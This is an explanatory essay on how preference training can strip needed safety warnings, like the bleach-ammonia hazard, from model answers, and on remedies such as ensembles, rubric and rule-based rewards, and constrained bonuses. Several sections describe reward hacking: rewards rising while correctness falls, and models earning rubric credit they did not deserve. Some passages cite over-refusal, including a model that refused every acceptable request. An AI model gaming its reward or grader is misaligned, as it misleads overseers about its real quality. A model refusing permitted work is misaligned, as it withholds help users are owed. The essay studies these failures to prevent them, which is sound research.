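If a model has stopped warning people about mixing bleach and ammonia, the annotators may have misjudged the warning, pooling their votes may have hidden how much it matters to a few people, or the reward model may have fit the votes poorly. Fixing one of these errors can leave the others unchanged or make them worse, so it helps to identify the cause before choosing a remedy.

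### Testing one piece of advice at a time

For the diagnosis, experts choose prompts where they agree that a particular piece of advice matters. The developer prepares two answers to each prompt that differ only in that advice. Ordinary preference data rarely isolate a piece of advice like this, because two answers usually differ in several respects. Annotators choose between the prepared answers, and the reward model scores both. The developer also samples many answers to the same prompts from the reference policy and the trained policy, and counts how many from each contain the advice.

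The test needs controls. A third version of each answer can replace the advice with an equally long pleasantry. If both additions lower the reward model's score by the same amount, the model is probably penalising length. The test should also include prompts where experts agree the advice is unnecessary, such as a question from a professional cleaner. Otherwise, a model that adds warnings to every answer would pass.

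Suppose 55% of annotators choose the bleach answer without the warning. A reward model that has learned their votes correctly puts that answer ahead by 0.20, so a lead of 0.50 would include 0.30 of reward-model error. (This assumes that the developer hasn't rescaled the scores after training.)

Separating annotator error from aggregation loss requires another round of votes. Each annotator reads about one person drawn at random from those who might ask the question. The description covers what the person keeps under the sink, what they already know, and what would happen after each answer. The annotator then chooses the better answer for that person and estimates how much is at stake.

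| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Annotators prefer the answer with the advice, but the reward model scores it lower | Reward-model error |
| Annotators reject the advice at first, but choose it for most askers once they know the askers' circumstances | Annotator error |
| Annotators who know the circumstances reject it for most askers, but the rest need it so much that the average favours it | Aggregation loss |
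| Annotators and reward model both favour the advice, but the trained policy gives it less often | A length penalty, competition for space, or training on other prompts |

Small samples of votes are too imprecise. With 100 votes, a result of 45% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Reducing that margin to two points takes about 2,400 votes, spread over many prompts.

The developer can't replace the experts with agreement among reward models or AI judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They treat each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. Adding any amount to the quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so we can't work out the true quality from the scores alone. If five reward models all score the bleach answer higher without the warning,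 the warning may be useless, or all five may be wrong by the same amount.

An outside check also has errors. Afrin and Shihab show that its random errors look exactly like a mistake shared by all the judges. They recommend using two checks that work in different ways, so their errors are unlikely to coincide. For household chemicals, a developer might combine toxicologists' opinions with poison-centre records. Even then, the test covers only advice that somebody thought to include.

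### Correcting the reward model

If the reward model is at fault, training it on more comparisons can help, as can collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers. KL penalties and early stopping only limit how far the policy follows the reward model's mistakes. Another common remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that their mistakes differ.

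In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. For a given task and size, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two reward models made from different pretrained models gave their highest scores to different drafts, out of the same 16, more than half of the time. A reward model with good test accuracy may therefore still not score the bleach warning as the annotators did.

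Combining five reward models worked better than using one to choose summaries of Reddit posts. Summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. That rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of models that shared their pretraining, and to 90% with an ensemble of models pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' mistakes.

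Some failures remained because every model in the ensemble made them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that were consistent with a news article, the summaries quickly became shorter and included fewer numbers. Leaving out numbers avoids getting them wrong, but it also makes a summary less informative. Training measurably removed useful content from a real model's answers in this case, though the reward came from a consistency checker and not from annotators' preferences.

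If J reward models have errors of equal variance σ² with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5, five reward models cut the variance by 40%, but adding more can't cut it by more than half. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar limit when several models judged answers to school mathematics problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

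Ensembles do even less to correct annotator error. If annotators voted 55 to 45 against the bleach warning and all five reward models learned that preference, their average score will also be higher for the answer without the warning.

A developer can also correct a reward model for particular shortcuts, which are features it rewards because they tended to accompany good answers in its training data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that reward models rely too much on length and on compliance with the request when they judge pairs of answers they haven't seen. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) have the developer list such features. Part of their method adds the squared correlation between the reward and each feature, calculated across a batch of answers, to the training penalty. They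 report that the corrected reward models were more accurate on unfamiliar data.

If a reward model has learned to give a lower score to any answer with a warning because annotators rejected many pointless ones, a developer could list "contains a warning" as a shortcut to correct for. The correction would push the average effect of warnings on the score towards zero, but it wouldn't help the reward model distinguish the warnings people need from the pointless ones. In a dataset where annotators had rightly favoured warnings, it would also remove some of the reward for including them.

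### Does cautious training backfire later?

Some developers train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons and then continue with reinforcement learning against a reward model. A high β in the first stage keeps the policy close to familiar text, but *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that it made later reward hacking worse. The researchers used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at three values of β, then optimised each version against three small reward models on school mathematics, where they could check the answers. Their measure of damage adds up how far the reward exceeded accuracy, after dividing each by its starting value. This was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

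This evidence is too weak to act on. Three numbers in random order are in ascending order one time in six, so the paper's claim of statistical significance doesn't hold. The value of β also set the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the three versions differed in both stages. For most of the training, the reward was behind accuracy by the paper's own definition, and the measure of damage excludes those periods.

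Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also has problems. They argue that a high β makes answers less varied and therefore easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. But the variety they measured was almost the same at all three levels of β, and the proof in their appendix reaches the opposite conclusion from the proposition.

The formula for the best policy predicts that a cautious first stage keeps the bleach warning in more answers. With a 55% majority against the warning, two stages at β = 0.1 cut the share of answers that contain it from 80% to 6.7%. If the first stage uses β = 1 instead, 31% of the final answers contain it. But a cautious first stage doesn't correct the reward in the second stage, which still removes most of the warnings.

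### Helping annotators see what is at stake

If annotators misjudge the warning, developers can ask people who know more. A toxicologist wouldn't mistake the line about ammonia for padding. But experts have biases of their own. An expert who has known about the gas for decades may consider the warning too obvious to mention, and one who treats poisonings every week may overestimate how common they are. Physicians also disagreed about many of the answers in HealthBench.

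Even judges who know the rules can forget that the asker's situation differs from their own. The OpenAI paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people in other countries.

Figures can correct some of these biases. If an annotator thinks only one asker in 200 needs the warning, learning that more than one in 101 does should change their vote, so even a rough survey estimate could help.

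An AI model can also point out what an annotator has missed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. A critique of the shorter bleach answer could point out that it omits the danger of mixing cleaners. But in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found that critic models reviewing code sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with a critic made fewer false reports than the critic alone. A critic that lists every conceivable omission would also encourage annotators to reward padding.

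Annotators could also wait to see what happens before they judge. That is slow, and it is unethical when the outcome could be poisonous gas, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. In their online shop, a language model predicts the result of the simulated customer's decision, such as whether the television has the right resolution, and the customer gives feedback only after seeing that result. The developer then uses the feedback for PPO or DPO as usual.

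The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the assistant described the product. An assistant gains nothing by raising a customer's hopes if the customer finds out the truth before giving feedback. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation sometimes makes mistakes, as long as the assistant's answer doesn't influence those mistakes.

In a study with 200 people, customers who used the assistant trained this way had an average purchase score of 0.43, compared with −0.16 for those who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback. They regretted 23% of their purchases, while the other group regretted 64%. Simulations with restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results. Although it was trained only on shopping, the model also did better on a general test of hallucination, scoring 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model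 and 0.43 after ordinary preference training.

The study used only ten shopping scenarios, and participants chose from a short menu of questions with prewritten replies. The researchers also knew which fact would decide whether a customer was satisfied. A simulation of household cleaning would help keep the warning in the answer only if it included the glass cleaner in the cupboard.

Simulated consequences could make the bleach problem worse if each evaluator saw what happens to only one simulated asker. In 19 cases out of 20, nothing bad would happen, and the evaluator would correctly prefer the shorter answer for that person. The share of votes against the warning would rise from 55% to 95%. The shop avoided this problem because the missing feature mattered to every customer who asked about it. For the bleach question, an evaluator would need to see all 20 outcomes together, including the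 poisoning.

### Recording how much the advice matters

Votes that are correct for each person can still add up to the wrong decision, and then better-informed annotators won't help. The developer needs to know how much each person gains or loses. An obvious first step is to replace the vote with a rating, but the scale has to be long enough. Suppose annotators rate the warning from −3 to +3. Of every 100 people, 95 give it −1 because it wastes a little of their time, and the five who would have been poisoned give it +3. The average is

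0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 3 = −0.80

so the warning still loses. It would win only if the five could give it more than 19 points.

A reward model may not make good use of the ratings either. Verhoeven and colleagues trained small reward models on pairs of answers from the PRISM dataset, in which users scored the answers they received. The training took account of the gap between the two scores in each pair. To find out what the models had memorised, the researchers trained the same model on 25 different selections of the data and left each pair out of five of those selections.

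A larger difference between a pair's scores made the reward model better at predicting the preferred answer if the pair was in the training data, but had almost no effect for other pairs unless it was extreme. The reward models had mostly memorised which preferences were strong, without learning to recognise strong preferences in new pairs. A reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Reward models for current chatbots are much bigger still and may generalise better.

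It may work better to tell annotators how many people the advice would affect. An annotator could read: "A thousand people will receive this answer. Fifty of them keep a cleaner that would produce poisonous gas. Should it include the warning?" The annotator then weighs 950 small losses against 50 large gains in a single judgement, so the vote no longer has to show how strong each person's preference is. Nobody seems to have tested whether this preserves warnings in a trained model. The method also needs an estimate of who is affected by each piece of advice, so it only works for hazards that somebody has already studied.

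### Rewarding the advice by name

Developers can also decide in advance what a good answer should contain and reward it directly. Mu and colleagues did this for refusals. They wrote simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "judges the user", and had a language model estimate the probability φ that each was true. The policy's reward became

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

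They chose the weights w using sets of answers whose correct order followed from their written policy. For each pair, the penalty was

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

so the better answer had to lead by at least 1 to avoid a penalty. If "warns against mixing bleach with ammonia" were one of the statements and the reward model put the shorter bleach answer 0.20 ahead, the weight would have to be about 1.2. At β = 0.05, that would put the warning in practically every answer.

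Before training, Mu and colleagues checked whether the combined reward ranked new examples correctly. Scores from the original reward model, which was trained only on helpfulness, didn't separate good refusals from bad ones or from answers with forbidden content. Adding the rules mostly fixed this. The researchers then trained large models in three ways, and members of their team judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

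| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With safety ratings from annotators | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with the rules made the model safer than training on helpfulness preferences alone, and led to far fewer needless refusals than training on safety ratings. The first model trained on safety ratings refused every acceptable request in the test set, because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals. The rules needed only 518 hand-labelled answers, but they also needed a capable grader. The largest model judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%. The rules concerned refusals and tone, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that rules could preserve a useful warning in a complete answer.

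Rules of this kind apply to whole classes of prompts, whereas a rubric lists criteria for one prompt. That suits advice better, because a question about bleach needs different warnings from one about soap. Researchers have begun to use HealthBench's criteria for training as well as testing. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) scores an answer by adding up the points for the criteria it meets and dividing by the total positive points available. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on 4,000 of HealthBench's conversations and keeps 1,000 for testing. *MetaRubric* (2026) starts with the physicians' criteria and adapts them during training.

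If the ammonia warning were one of eleven equally weighted criteria and nothing else affected the reward, including it would add 1/11, or about 0.09, to the reward. At β = 0.1, this would raise the share of bleach answers with the warning from 80% to 91%. The other 9% would still omit it, so a critical warning should carry more weight than an optional detail.

Models can learn to get credit for criteria they haven't met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with one AI model grading its answers during training. Every 25 steps, three stronger judges checked the answers against the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, all three judges rejected 39% of the new credit in medicine at first and 65% later. With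 the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, all three rejected between 15% and 21%, and the share didn't rise during training.

The graders made three common mistakes, each responsible for about a third of the undeserved credit. They accepted part of what a criterion required, assumed something the answer hadn't stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. For example, if a criterion required a warning about both ammonia and acids, a careless grader might accept a warning about ammonia alone. It might also give credit for "open a window", because that implies fumes, or for "take care with household chemicals". None of these answers would warn a reader about vinegar, which is an acid.

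Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect when training has stopped helping without using an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. When the gap between the two probabilities stopped shrinking, the answers had usually stopped improving according to the stronger judges too. This method doesn't measure whether the rubric itself is good.

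Even with the accurate grader, strong judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The criteria in these datasets only added points, so the model had little reason to leave anything out. Training on such rubrics can therefore keep a useful warning in the answer but also add a lot of unnecessary content. Criteria that deduct points for false or useless content should help, but somebody has to think of them.

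### Setting a minimum for the warning

A developer who wants the warning in at least 95% of answers can make that a condition of training. This is constrained optimisation. The developer maximises the usual objective subject to

share of answers with the warning ≥ 0.95

The standard way to solve such a problem is to add λ × (share of answers with the warning − 0.95) to the objective, where λ is zero or positive. For the policy, λ works like a bonus for every answer that contains the warning. The odds of the warning in the best policy become

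π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((λ − gap)/β)

where the gap is the reward model's lead for the shorter answer. Solving for the bonus gives

λ = gap + β × log(target odds / starting odds)

Suppose β is 0.05, the gap is 0.20 and the reference policy gives the warning in 80% of answers, or odds of 4 to 1. Without a bonus, training cuts that share to 6.8%. A bonus of 0.20 cancels the gap and keeps the share at 80%. Raising it to 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, requires a bonus of 0.20 + 0.05 × log(19/4), or about 0.28.

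| Target share | Bonus needed at β = 0.05 | Bonus needed at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Above 80%, a higher β increases the bonus required, because the KL penalty now discourages adding the warning, just as it previously discouraged removing it.

In practice the developer doesn't know the gap exactly, and it may change during training. The usual solution is to adjust the bonus at regular intervals:

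new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (target share − measured share))

If 35% of answers contain the warning, the target is 95% and the step size is 0.1, the bonus rises by 0.06. It stops rising when the policy reaches the target, and it falls to zero if the policy would give the warning often enough without it. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues used the same principle to limit harmful content. They trained separate models to score helpfulness and harm, and adjusted the weight on harm during training. Their limit applied to harmful content, so an answer that merely omitted a warning could still satisfy it.

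The bonus can work only if the policy sometimes writes the warning. If only one answer in 1,000 contained it at the start of training, a bonus of about 0.69 would, according to the formula, raise that share to 95%. But training might sample so few of those answers that the policy would hardly learn from them. The developer would first have to train the policy on example answers that include the warning.

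Annotators will like the result slightly less. If they still prefer the shorter answer 55% of the time, a policy that gives the warning 95% of the time loses about 54% of comparisons with the policy trained without a bonus. A developer who releases whichever policy wins more comparisons would therefore undo the correction.

The bonus also has to be limited to prompts that need a warning, or it will bring back the stock disclaimers that annotators were right to reject. Suppose the developer gives a bonus of 0.28 for any cautionary line on any prompt. One such line, telling people to consult a professional, is worth −0.89 units to the average asker. If 20% of the reference policy's answers contained it and annotators voted 55 to 45 against it, training without a bonus would leave it in fewer than 1% of answers. With the bonus, it appears in about 54%, and the average asker loses about 0.48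 units. On prompts like the bleach question, the same bonus gains about 3.6 units. If fewer than about 12% of prompts need a warning, the bonus does more harm than good overall.

Restricting it to prompts that mention bleach would avoid most of this harm, but an average over those prompts can hide failures. A policy could include warnings in 95% of its answers by always warning people who ask about mould and never warning the few who ask about cleaning up after a cat, whose urine can give off ammonia. The developer can set a separate minimum for each kind of question, but would then have more categories to define and measure. The program that counts the warnings must also check that they name the dangerous substances, because otherwise "take care with household chemicals" would receive the full bonus.
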